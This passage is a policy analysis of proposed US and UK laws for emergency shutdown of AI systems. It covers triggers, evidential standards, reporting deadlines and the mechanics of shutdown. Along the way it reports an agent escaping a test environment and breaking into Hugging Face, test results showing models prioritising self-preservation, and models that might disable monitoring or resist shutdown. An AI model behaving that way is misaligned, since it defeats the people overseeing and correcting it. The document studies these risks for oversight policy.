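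All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a model, or provoking it into bad behaviour, to find its faults. Without the exclusion, a company that tested its models thoroughly would create grounds for an order against itself.

The exclusion works badly when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, according to DW, an OpenAI agent trying to complete its task during a test escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a start-up where developers share AI models. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the break-in was presumably not red-teaming. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

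Oddly, the wording leaves room for doubt even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to this incident. The timing may explain this, because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A drafter could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects anything outside the test environment.

### Acting on warning signs or on harm

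Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare proposals for shutting down AI systems with the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, without waiting for an accident. The argument for shutting down an AI system before it causes harm is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, or where the system might soon be able to prevent a shutdown.

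But a plant's engineers know roughly what pressure will burst a tank, and they have a gauge that measures it. AI has nothing as reliable. An article in CyberScoop opposing the American bill points out that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has not finished its security standards for AI agents, and argues that this work should come first. Officials who had to act on warning signs today would have no agreed list of them, and two competent experts could disagree about the same behaviour.

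The law's effect depends heavily on whether test results can justify an order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* cites a finding that models such as DeepSeek-R1 put self-preservation ahead of human safety in 94% of test scenarios. If such a result were enough for an order, the government could shut down a widely used model that had never hurt anybody because of what it did in situations researchers invented. If test results can never count, as in the American bill, the government has to ignore some of the best evidence it could get before a disaster. A sensible compromise would let test results support an order when there is also evidence of similar behaviour in ordinary use.

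A law that permits an order only after harm has occurred avoids most of these disputes. Everyone can see that a hospital has lost its records, and a company knows in advance what would expose it to an order. But the order may come too late. Past harm is also a poor guide to future risk, since a faulty model may have caused an accident that cannot happen again.

NC12 falls between the two, since it requires an existing compromise but only a risk of catastrophe. This works well for cyber attacks, because a break-in is a fairly definite event and usually comes before the worst damage. It does not work for weapons design, where there may be no comparable event between a user's first question and the attack.

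Peers have argued about similar words elsewhere in the Bill. In August, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing the definition of an "incident" from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" such an effect. According to UK Parliament's list of amendments, she also wanted to remove events that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data centre incident. Her amendments concern the incidents that companies must manage and report.

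There is a good case for using the wider wording for reporting. A report on a near miss takes some staff time and may help other companies avoid the same fault. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* makes a related argument in support of the European Commission's inclusion of cyber security breaches among the serious incidents that AI companies should report. It argues that relying only on the definition written for AI systems would risk defeating the purpose of reporting, which is to tell governments about risks that companies already know of.

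A mistaken shutdown does much more harm than an unnecessary report, so Neville-Jones's narrower wording is better suited to a shutdown power. The American bill would require companies to report every "covered incident" within 15 days, and any such incident would also permit an order. Congress could keep the wide definition for reports and add a narrower one for orders. Officials could then learn from the reports which warning signs come before serious harm, and improve the trigger accordingly.

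### Fixed numbers or broad words

The American thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are hard for a minister to stretch, and a company or a judge can check them against the company's records.

But officials may not know the number in time. Estimates for the Jaguar Land Rover attack still differed by £500 million when MPs debated the Bill the following year. An outage could pass $100 million within hours, but nobody could prove it until accountants had worked through the claims. The number of deaths can also be uncertain. If a model gave bad medical advice in many hospitals, doctors might take months to connect the cases.

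A single figure also sets the same test for very different events. Marks & Spencer's half-year profits fell from £390 million to £3 million after its attack, a drop far above the American threshold, but shoppers could mostly go elsewhere. A cyber attack on Redcar's council cost £10.4 million, far below the threshold, but people who depend on a council for social care cannot switch to another. Inflation would also gradually lower the dollar figure in real terms. The bill requires annual updates to the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, but not to this figure.

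Broad words such as "large-scale" let a minister take account of harm that is hard to value in money, such as an hour without emergency calls, but they also let the minister decide what the words mean. NC12 does not specify whether disruption in one town is large-scale, and judges are usually reluctant to overrule a minister on a question of national security.

Baroness Kidron's amendment on data centres, in the UK Parliament's later August list, uses another broad phrase, "significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society". This would add the economic harm that NC12 leaves out, but it would be too easy to meet as the trigger for a shutdown, since a long failure of a popular payment app could qualify.

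A statute could combine the two methods. It could use broad words and list what the minister must consider, such as how many people the harm affects, how long it will last and whether they have a substitute. It could then add that harm likely to kill at least 10 people always counts. Because the figure applies to likely harm, the minister would not have to wait until 10 people had died, although the minister's prediction could still be wrong.

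### The complaint that the grounds are unclear

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) criticised the kill switch proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October article in the online journal *Lawfare*. According to the summary at the head of the article, it is "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

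Critics have good grounds for saying that both proposals leave it unclear when an order could be made. A company could read the American definition of a loss-of-control scenario carefully and still not know whether a misbehaving AI agent had exposed it to an order. A data centre operator could not tell from NC12 how much an AI system must contribute to an attack, or what counts as "large-scale".

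When Lieu introduced the bill, he said the federal government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). He has a point, because the Commerce Department acted in June without a published standard. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would at least have to identify a covered incident, and the company could dispute it. But this process would not make "rogue" any easier to define.

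Moran's defence is more general. In a report carried by the Office of Ted Lieu, he argued that good stewardship requires people to remain able to control the technology they create. That is a good argument for making companies install and test shutdown controls, but it does not establish when the government should be able to use them against a company's wishes.

ControlAI quotes Sobel on a more specific danger, co-ordinated cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. NC12's definition fits those attacks well. Its vague words would cause the most trouble in smaller incidents, where an AI system played some part in an attack but was not driving it.

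Supporters could also say that some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might fail. This is a convincing reason to leave room in defining what has gone wrong, but a much less convincing one for leaving the other elements vague. A legislature can require that the harm be imminent, or that milder measures would not work, without foreseeing the technology.

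### Three alternative wordings

A drafter who wanted to keep NC12's focus on cyber attacks, but make the power a genuine last resort, could replace its definition with this:

> The Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that (a) the operation of an AI system is causing, or substantially contributing to, a compromise of a relevant network and information system; (b) the compromise is likely to cause large-scale harm before any less restrictive measure could prevent it; and (c) stopping the AI system is likely to prevent or significantly reduce that harm.

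The present tense in (a) would exclude a chatbot that translated an email or helped write malicious software last month. Paragraph (b) combines imminence with the test of lesser means, so how imminent the harm must be depends on how long a milder remedy would take. If hackers were waiting in a water company's network, the minister would have to let the company remove them, but could act at once if they were about to poison the supply.

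The definition uses "substantially" rather than "materially" because "materially" might exclude very little. English courts have treated any contribution to an injury that is more than negligible as material. A drafter might otherwise copy the word from another amendment in the June debate, which would have required officials to share information about incidents that "materially involve" machine learning.

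This wording would be hard for officials to apply, because they would have to predict the effects of the attack, the milder remedies and the shutdown. It would still require that a system has been compromised, so it would not cover weapons design.

A second version could follow the government's own drafting. UK Parliament printed a set of government amendments in September that would let ministers direct companies about risky suppliers. The minister would have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from the supplier's goods, services or facilities, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The direction could require a company to disable a product, even one from a foreign supplier. Adapted to AI, the test might read:

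> The Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that the operation of an AI system poses a serious risk to national security or human life, and that the direction is necessary to reduce that risk and proportionate to it.

This wording would cover a model that helps to design a pathogen and a model that has escaped its developer's control, whether or not a network has been compromised. It omits "could arise" because a risk could arise from almost any capable model. Of the three wordings, it would fill the most of the gap in existing law but limit the government the least. An official who sincerely believed that the Fable 5 jailbreak was a serious danger could probably have met this test in June.

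The American bill needs a narrower idea of loss of control and a trigger that looks ahead. Congress could require the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "is occurring, is imminent or is likely to recur", and redefine the widest ground:

> A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a covered technology pursues an unintended goal with effects outside a controlled test environment, and either (a) prevents its developer or operator from promptly correcting or stopping it, or (b) creates a substantial risk of at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

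The coding agent that deletes a test would no longer qualify if its operator could correct it, and an incident that the company had permanently fixed would not qualify either. A model that disabled its monitoring and could not be stopped would still qualify, even if it had harmed no one. The Secretary could also act before the tenth death, as most readers of the bill's publicity probably expect. The company and the Secretary could still disagree about whether a risk was substantial, as Anthropic and American officials disagreed about the jailbreak.

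## Setting how certain the government must be

Whatever trigger a legislature chooses, officials will have to decide whether it has been met before they have all the facts. The evidential standard sets how sure they must be. A high standard may make the government wait for proof while the damage spreads, but a low one may let it close working services over a mistaken suspicion. Judges have interpreted the usual wordings of this standard many times, mostly in cases about arrest, detention and deportation, so a drafter can predict fairly well what each would mean in a dispute over an AI system.

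### How courts read the usual phrases

| Phrase | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Some facts that would make a fair-minded person suspect the claim | Police powers of arrest in Britain |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Facts that would incline a reasonable person to accept the claim | NC12; Canada's lapsed clause 17 |
| "Is satisfied" or "considers" | A decision-maker who is actually persuaded, and not irrationally | Australia's Part 3A; clause 43 of the British Bill |
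| "Determines" | A finding that the agency can support with reasons and evidence | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | Ordinary civil trials |

Suspicion is the least demanding standard. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), a Malaysian appeal to the Privy Council in London, Lord Devlin summed it up as "I suspect but I cannot prove". The suspicion can be based on facts supplied by someone else. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld an arrest by a constable who had relied only on a briefing. Lord Steyn added that an order to make the arrest, without reasons, would not have been enough. A minister could presumably rely on a summary from the AI Security Institute in the same way, provided it gave some reasons.

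Belief requires more than suspicion. In *George v Rockett* (1990), the High Court of Australia described belief as an inclination to accept a claim rather than reject it, which may still leave something to guesswork. In *Mugesera* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada said that "reasonable grounds to believe" requires more than mere suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities, and that there must be compelling and credible information. Judges seldom express either standard as a percentage.

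The word "reasonable" normally allows a court to check the evidence itself, but judges have not always done so in a crisis. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1941 wartime detention case, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who honestly thought he had "reasonable cause to believe" a man was hostile did not have to prove that cause to a court. Lord Atkin dissented, and later judges adopted his view. British courts now treat the phrase as an objective test, but a drafter might still worry about how firmly they would apply it in an emergency.

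"Is satisfied" specifies who must be persuaded but not how strong the evidence must be, so it does not really belong on the same scale. The House of Lords held in the *Tameside* case (1976) that judges may ask whether the necessary facts existed and whether a reasonable minister could have reached the same conclusion. This test rules out an absurd decision but allows one based on fairly weak evidence. A drafter who wanted to specify both the decision-maker and the strength of the evidence could write "is satisfied on reasonable grounds".

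The balance of probabilities is the strictest standard in the table, and Parliament has wavered over requiring it for urgent powers. Under a 2011 Act, the Home Secretary could restrict a terrorism suspect's movements on a reasonable belief that the person had been involved in terrorism. Parliament raised the test to the balance of probabilities in 2015, then lowered it in 2021.

This standard also suits past events better than predictions. In *Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, Lord Hoffmann reasoned that checking whether each past allegation is proved cannot settle how dangerous a person will be. A shutdown involves both kinds of question. Engineers may be able to establish whether a model has broken into a network, but whether it will go on to disable the network is a judgement about risk. A statute could sensibly set a stricter standard for past events than for predictions.

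### What the two drafts require

NC12 puts one uncertain judgement inside another, because the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a "reasonable likelihood" of catastrophe. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is involved and, if it is, a 30% chance of large-scale disruption. Both figures might satisfy the clause's wording, but together they give only a 15% chance of a disaster in which AI plays a part. That may well be enough to justify acting, but it is much less certainty than an MP might expect from a clause about "last-resort powers".

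Another part of NC12 has an even lower threshold. In the text published by UK Parliament, regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designates, close premises and turn off systems on a reasonable belief that an operator is breaking its duties, has broken them or "may be about to". Read literally, this could allow officials to close a building because its operator seemed likely to skip a required emergency exercise, even if there were no AI emergency. Sobel probably did not intend this. Requiring an emergency before anyone uses these enforcement powers to close a site would fix it.

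The AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard of evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. American courts would probably apply their default test and ask whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. Under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice follows from them. But in *Baltimore Gas* (also 1983), the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Homeland Security Secretary would have a strong argument that AI safety is at those frontiers.

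The verb in a shutdown law can affect how far courts can review the government's decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a law letting the head of the CIA dismiss staff whenever he should "deem" it advisable left judges no real standard to apply, although they could still hear constitutional claims. One news report of California's plan described officials shutting down systems they "deem dangerous". If a legislator copied that word into a federal bill, a company might find it very hard to challenge the evidence for a shutdown.

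Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, but can order a shutdown without either beforehand. The difference makes sense because an emergency, unlike a fine, cannot wait for a hearing. But a shutdown could easily cost a company more than the fine, so the benefit of acting quickly has to outweigh the greater chance of a mistake.

### When an order is worth giving

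An evidential standard concerns only how likely the threat is. A sensible official would also want to know how bad it could be, whether the order would help, and how much damage the order would do. A simple rule from decision theory combines all four. Ordering is worthwhile, on average, when

**p × e × H > C**

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm if nobody acts, e is the share of that harm the order would prevent, and C is the cost of the order. The left side is the harm the order prevents on average. Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest value of p at which the order is worth its cost.

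In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI system may be preparing an attack that would cause £10 billion of harm. Closing the data centre would cost £200 million and prevent half the harm. Slowing the model would cost £10 million and prevent 30% of the harm.

| Chance that the threat is real | Average gain or loss from closing the data centre | Average gain or loss from slowing the model |
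|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −£190 million | −£4 million |
| 2% | −£100 million | +£50 million |
| 6% | +£100 million | +£170 million |
| 20% | +£800 million | +£590 million |

Closing the data centre is better than doing nothing once p is above 4%, which is £200 million divided by £5 billion. Slowing the model is better than doing nothing once p is above about 0.33%. But closure is better than slowing only when p is above 9.5%, because it costs £190 million more and would prevent a further £2 billion of harm if the threat were real.

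At probabilities between 4% and 9.5%, an official who compared closure only with doing nothing would wrongly close the data centre. This is a practical reason, separate from fairness to the company, to make the minister consider milder measures.

A fixed legal standard can block a closure that is worthwhile or allow one that isn't. If the chance of harm were 40%, closing the data centre in this example would save £1.8 billion on average, but the balance of probabilities would forbid it. If the threatened harm were only £500 million, closing would be worth its cost only when the chance of harm was above 80%, but the same standard would allow it at 51%.

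### What large outages have cost

The £200 million in the example is invented, but recent accidents give some idea of what a closure might cost.

The closest physical comparison is a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. 647 government systems went offline, a count that officials later raised to 709. The fire directly damaged only 96 of them. Officials switched off most of the others as a precaution, much as they would under a shutdown order. Postal banking and digital identity services stopped, and restoring everything took weeks. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. Much of the harm was lost time and lost records, which are hard to value in money.

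On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon Web Services database disrupted the company's main cloud region, in Virginia, for about 15 hours. The outage also affected banks and a government tax service in Britain. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, or roughly £30 million to £430 million. The full loss was probably higher, because insurance usually excludes short interruptions and many firms are uninsured. The example's £200 million is within CyberCube's range, although the AWS outage affected a whole region and a shutdown order might close only one building.

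The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much worse. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, so airlines and hospitals were still recovering days later. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. If closing a data centre did that much damage, the chance that the threat in the earlier example was real would have to be above 80% to justify the closure, compared with 4%.

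These were accidents, and a planned shutdown should do less damage if the operator can warn its customers and save their data first. But a shutdown order could last longer than a repair. The damage depends so heavily on who uses the building, and whether they have backups, that a single national estimate would be almost useless. Officials would need an estimate for each large site before an emergency.

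The American bill does too little to make the government weigh the damage a shutdown order would cause. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on companies' shutdown equipment, but the order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court might well interpret "proportionate" to include harm to bystanders, but the bill does not explicitly require this. Congress could fix this by adding the same duty to consider critical infrastructure to the emergency power.

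### False alarms

Real attempts by an AI system to cause a catastrophe are presumably much rarer than events that look like them. An unusual burst of network traffic might be an escaping model, but it will usually be a customer moving files. When real cases are rare, most of the threats that even good assessors confirm will be false alarms.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government receives 1,000 alerts and 2 are real. Its assessors confirm 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the rest. On average they confirm 1.8 real threats and about 10 false ones, so only about 15% of the confirmed alerts that reach the minister are real, even though the assessors judge 99% of the false alerts correctly.

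Ordering the closure could still be right at 15%, which is above both the 4% threshold and the 9.5% at which closing the data centre becomes better than slowing the model. If the government closed a data centre after each of the 12 or so confirmed alerts, it would spend about £2.4 billion and prevent about £9 billion of harm on average, but about 10 of the 12 closures would turn out to have been unnecessary. People readily accept fire alarms even though most evacuations are unnecessary, but an evacuation costs much less than closing a data centre.

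The result depends heavily on how accurate the assessment is. If the assessors wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless alerts instead of 1%, only about 3.5% of confirmed alerts would be real. Closing the data centre would then lose money on average, while slowing the model would still be worthwhile. If a second team checked every confirmed alert, and both teams had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, about 94% of the alerts that passed both checks would be real. But two teams reading the same logs are likely to make the same mistakes, and the second check would also dismiss some real threats.

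Whether a 15% chance is enough also depends on what the minister must believe. A 15% chance that an AI system had broken into a network would probably support a reasonable suspicion of a break-in but not a reasonable belief in one, so NC12 would not allow an order. If everyone agreed that the break-in had happened, and 15% was the chance of a catastrophe following, NC12 might allow an order, because the minister could be quite sure that a risk of that size existed. For drafters, the choice between "a threat" and "a risk of a threat" may therefore matter more than the choice between "suspect" and "believe".

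### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works only if every harm is measured in the same unit, which is awkward when people may die. British government economists value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they judge road schemes and similar projects. At that value, ten deaths come to £20 million, so the rule would not justify closing a £200 million data centre to save ten people even if their deaths were certain, though most ministers would close it. American transport officials use about $13 million, which puts ten deaths at $130 million. That is close to the $100 million of economic damage that Lieu's bill treats as an alternative to ten deaths, though this may be a coincidence. A closure can also kill people if it cuts off a hospital's records, and a minister may reasonably feel more responsible for those deaths than for deaths an attacker causes.

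Nobody has a reliable value of p for the gravest dangers either. An insurer can estimate the chance of a data centre fire from past fires, but no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that a shutdown power is meant to prevent. If one expert put the chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, the rule would support closure on the second estimate but not the first, and averaging the two would hide their disagreement. Slowing the model, the milder measure, is worthwhile at 10% and loses just £7 million on average at 0.1%, so a minister who cannot tell which expert is right can choose it without much regret.

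The rule is also easy to abuse, because a very large H can make up for almost no evidence. If officials put the possible harm at £1 trillion, they could close the data centre on a 0.04% chance of it. Someone could probably argue that any leading model poses a risk that high. Supporters of a shutdown power often stress how large a disaster could be, and they may be right, but that is not evidence that one is under way. A statute should therefore require specific facts about the system in question, however large the feared harm.

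Repeated use also changes the figures, which a calculation that treats each order separately would miss. After several mistaken closures, data centre operators might resist the next order, and companies might stop volunteering the information that led to the earlier ones. An attacker who learned what triggers a closure could provoke one to get the government to disable a rival or a hospital. Some of the harm from closures would decrease, since customers would learn to keep backups elsewhere.

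For these reasons, it would be a mistake to write the formula into an Act, but it does support a standard that rises with the harm the measure would cause. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to make a company preserve its logs or slow a model for a few hours. Suspending the model could require reasonable grounds to believe that the threat is real, and closing a shared data centre could require the same grounds plus a written estimate of the harm to its other customers. The standard could also rise with time, because a mistake is easier to excuse on the first night than after a week of investigation.

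### Evidence in the first hours

A short delay to gather evidence can be worth more than an immediate order. Suppose that six hours of checking would establish for certain whether the threat in the example was real, but would cut the share of harm that closure could prevent from 50% to 40%. If the threat has a 6% chance of being real, closing at once gains £100 million on average and waiting gains £228 million, because the minister would nearly always find that no closure was needed. At a 50% chance, closing at once is better by £400 million. The two options gain the same at about 17%. Real checks are less conclusive, but information that arrives within hours can still be valuable.

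The company running the model has most of that information. Its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system is doing, can show which accounts gave the instructions, what the model tried to reach and whether somebody was directing it. The victim of an attack has evidence of which machines were affected and when. Intelligence agencies may know who is behind the attack but may be unable to reveal how they know. Government testers may already know whether the model can do what it seems to be doing.

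All of these sources can be misleading. A company may play down a fault, and a victim may blame AI for an ordinary break-in. If a model has interfered with its own monitoring, the records may be wrong when they matter most. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber security (NIST, NSA and CISA), advises companies to check and secure the monitors themselves as well as watching for unexpected activity. Its ten practices also include collecting and keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government.

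The practices are voluntary, and official methods are still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI.) Until there is an agreed method, a company and the government may rely on different records, or disagree about what the same records prove.

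Lieu's bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident, which is reasonable for a full investigation but far too slow to inform an emergency order. The AWS outage was over in 15 hours, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. The Secretary might first hear of an incident from a victim or a newspaper and have to decide with very little information, while the company could lawfully keep the best evidence to itself for another two weeks.

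Congress set a much shorter limit in a 2022 Act, which told CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA could therefore hear from an attacked power company in three days but wait 15 days to hear from the developer of the model used in the attack.

The British Bill's 24-hour deadline is stricter still, and the news site DIGIT notes that companies would have to report breaches of integrity or confidentiality as well as disrupted services. That could reveal an intruder who was reading files before anything stopped working. Howse reported in September that the government had widened the range of data companies must consider when deciding whether to report. But the duty applies to regulated companies, and a model's developer is often not one. The government would therefore tend to hear quickly from the victim but might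 not hear at all from the developer, which holds the telemetry.

The American bill has two more gaps. First, a company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry only once it has received an order. By then, it may have routinely deleted the logs that would have shown whether the order was justified. The Secretary could subpoena documents earlier, but only after learning that there was something to ask for. Second, the exclusion for structured testing also applies to reports, so the Secretary might never receive one about an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The agencies' voluntary practices do cover the stage that the bill leaves out, since they are written mainly for training and testing.

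The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so its sponsors could change the deadline. A better rule would have two steps. The company would send a brief notice within 24 hours of finding evidence of what the bill calls a "credible risk", and would keep all relevant logs from then on. The full report could follow within 15 days. Companies will hesitate to send a notice that might lead to a shutdown, so the law should state that sending one is not an admission that a covered incident has occurred. The bill already helps by exempting submitted non-public information from freedom of information requests.

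Reports of near misses would also help, by showing how often alarming behaviour turns out to be harmless. In February, Ben Spencer proposed adding a question to the British Bill's reporting clause about whether an incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to that sector, even if somebody had prevented the damage, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). A few years of such reports would give assessors a real figure to replace the invented 2 in 1,000.

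## Writing what the order requires, how it is carried out and how it ends

A minister with enough evidence to act still has to turn the decision into instructions that engineers can follow at any hour. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This criticism is slightly unfair to the two main texts, which each cover several stages of an order.

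| Stage | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | No method specified | Secure channels for the minister's messages |
| Confirmation | Company confirms that it has carried out the order | Not mentioned |
| The stop | Any proportionate action, including four listed ones | Shutdown of an AI system or data centre |
| Notice to users | Every operator and user, as far as practicable | Not mentioned |
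| Records | Company keeps the weights and telemetry | Not mentioned, apart from an incident report |
| Verification | Audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | Not mentioned |
| Restart | Not mentioned | Incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Expiry | None | None |

The American bill covers the hours after an order in fair detail, while NC12 deals mainly with preparation and restart. A drafter could combine the two with little conflict.

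### Delivering an order and confirming it

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 reached Anthropic as a letter. Anyone who could convincingly forge such a letter could take a popular AI service offline, so a company needs a quick way to check that an order is genuine. The order can carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company can also call a government office back on a number agreed in advance.

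Emergency channels tend to fail through neglect. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that Washington and Moscow send test messages over their crisis hotline every hour. A weekly test would probably be enough for a data centre, and would reveal any out-of-date telephone numbers.

Someone with authority to carry out the order also has to be there to receive it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical AI company whose model starts misbehaving at one in the morning. By five, the security team understands the problem, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults a written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. A statute could require each company to have someone on duty who may shut a system down in the same way when a valid order arrives.

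The company should confirm that it has received and understood the order, and confirm again once it has carried it out. The American bill requires only the second confirmation, "as soon as practicable". Without the first, officials who had heard nothing for three hours would not know whether engineers were working on the shutdown or had never seen the order.

The order should state which model and versions it covers, what measure it requires, the deadline, and whether the company's own staff may keep using the model. It should also give the reason, because engineers cannot suggest a narrower way to remove the danger unless they know what it is. Anthropic said the June letter contained no specific details of the government's national security concern.

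### Measures short of a shutdown

The American bill describes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a range of steps that a company can match to the severity and urgency of the risk. The bill does not cite the 2023 paper, but it uses the same term and similar measures, so it fairly clearly draws on the paper.

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, most public work on catastrophic risk from AI was about testing models before release. They argued that tests would miss some dangers and that people would find ways to make a model more capable after its release, so developers needed ways to restrict a model that customers were already using. They sorted these "deployment corrections" into five groups: limits on particular users, on how often people can use the model, on its capabilities, and on what people may use it for, as well as shutdown.

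| Measure in the American bill | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Limits the model's output, its users' access or the computers assigned to it | The harm may continue at a lower rate |
| Disabling a capability | Turns off a function such as web browsing, or filters some answers | Users may find a way round a filter |
| Suspending | Pauses the model, intending to resume | Customers lose the service, though perhaps briefly |
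| Shutting down | Stops the model for everyone | The most disruptive for customers |
| Moving to a backup | Switches dependent operations to another system or an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same fault |

The right measure depends on the danger. A filter may be enough to block dangerous biological designs, while a cap on output suits a campaign of mass-produced false stories, where quantity is much of the problem. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company discovers that criminals and political agitators are running large numbers of agents on its model. It reintroduces an hourly limit on requests for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. Such an exemption is useful to drafters because it protects the people a full shutdown would hurt most.

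*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that the measures depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for using them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks had no common approach to escalating a risk, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, a statute can list the measures, but officials will have to work out for themselves which one each incident requires.

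The American bill would require companies to be able to do only four things: stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider also requiring the graduated measures, such as slowing the model, but may decide against it. An emergency order can demand any proportionate action, so the Secretary could order a company to slow its model and then find that it had never built a way to do so. Congress could avoid this by requiring the graduated measures too.

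NC12 mentions only shutdown, so it gives a minister no power to order a company to turn off one faulty function. The minister could threaten to close the whole system, and the company might well agree to turn off the function. Oddly, officials would have more choice when enforcing the duties on operators. The UK Parliament text would let regulations authorise them to take "any other action necessary to control the risk" if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking those duties.

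A wider choice of measures also creates a risk of overuse, because a government that would hesitate to close a service with millions of users might readily slow it, or block its answers on a subject that ministers found awkward. The official should therefore have to give reasons and set a time limit for the mild measures as well.

### Why a large AI system is hard to stop

There is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is partly because companies keep copies of a model in several places so that a fire or a power cut doesn't interrupt the service. If one site fails, software automatically sends users to another and may start extra copies there. Closing a single data centre could therefore just move the dangerous activity to another city.

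An orderly shutdown deals with this by following a sequence, which might look like this:

1. Engineers stop the software that starts new copies or moves work between sites.
2. They cut the model's connections to outside systems and stop accepting requests.
3. They move essential customers to a backup.
4. They save the logs and any evidence in the computers' working memory.
5. They end the programs that run the model, and block access to the weights.

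If the model is attacking something, the second step, disconnecting the network, should come first. It stops most outside effects while leaving the computers on, so investigators can still examine them. Cutting the power erases whatever is in working memory, including some of the evidence, and other customers' databases may need repair.

A model might also interfere with its own shutdown, so the controls should be on systems that it cannot reach.

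Cutting the power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres have batteries and generators for outages. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand to switch to backup power at once, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026). That is more than the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Colgan and colleagues identify two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, and that if companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

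Someone at the site would therefore have to disconnect the backup supply too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within a year, but warns that it would harm other users if the building also housed important computing unrelated to AI, and recommends keeping the two apart. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if AI systems are confined to data centres. Both judgements are about the engineering, which is probably the easier part of a shutdown.

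A shutdown can also affect the electricity grid, because the sudden loss of a large data centre's demand can raise the grid's frequency and the local voltage. Reconnecting the site rapidly can lower both, as *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains. The operator of a very large site should reduce its demand in steps and warn the grid operator first, unless the danger leaves no time.

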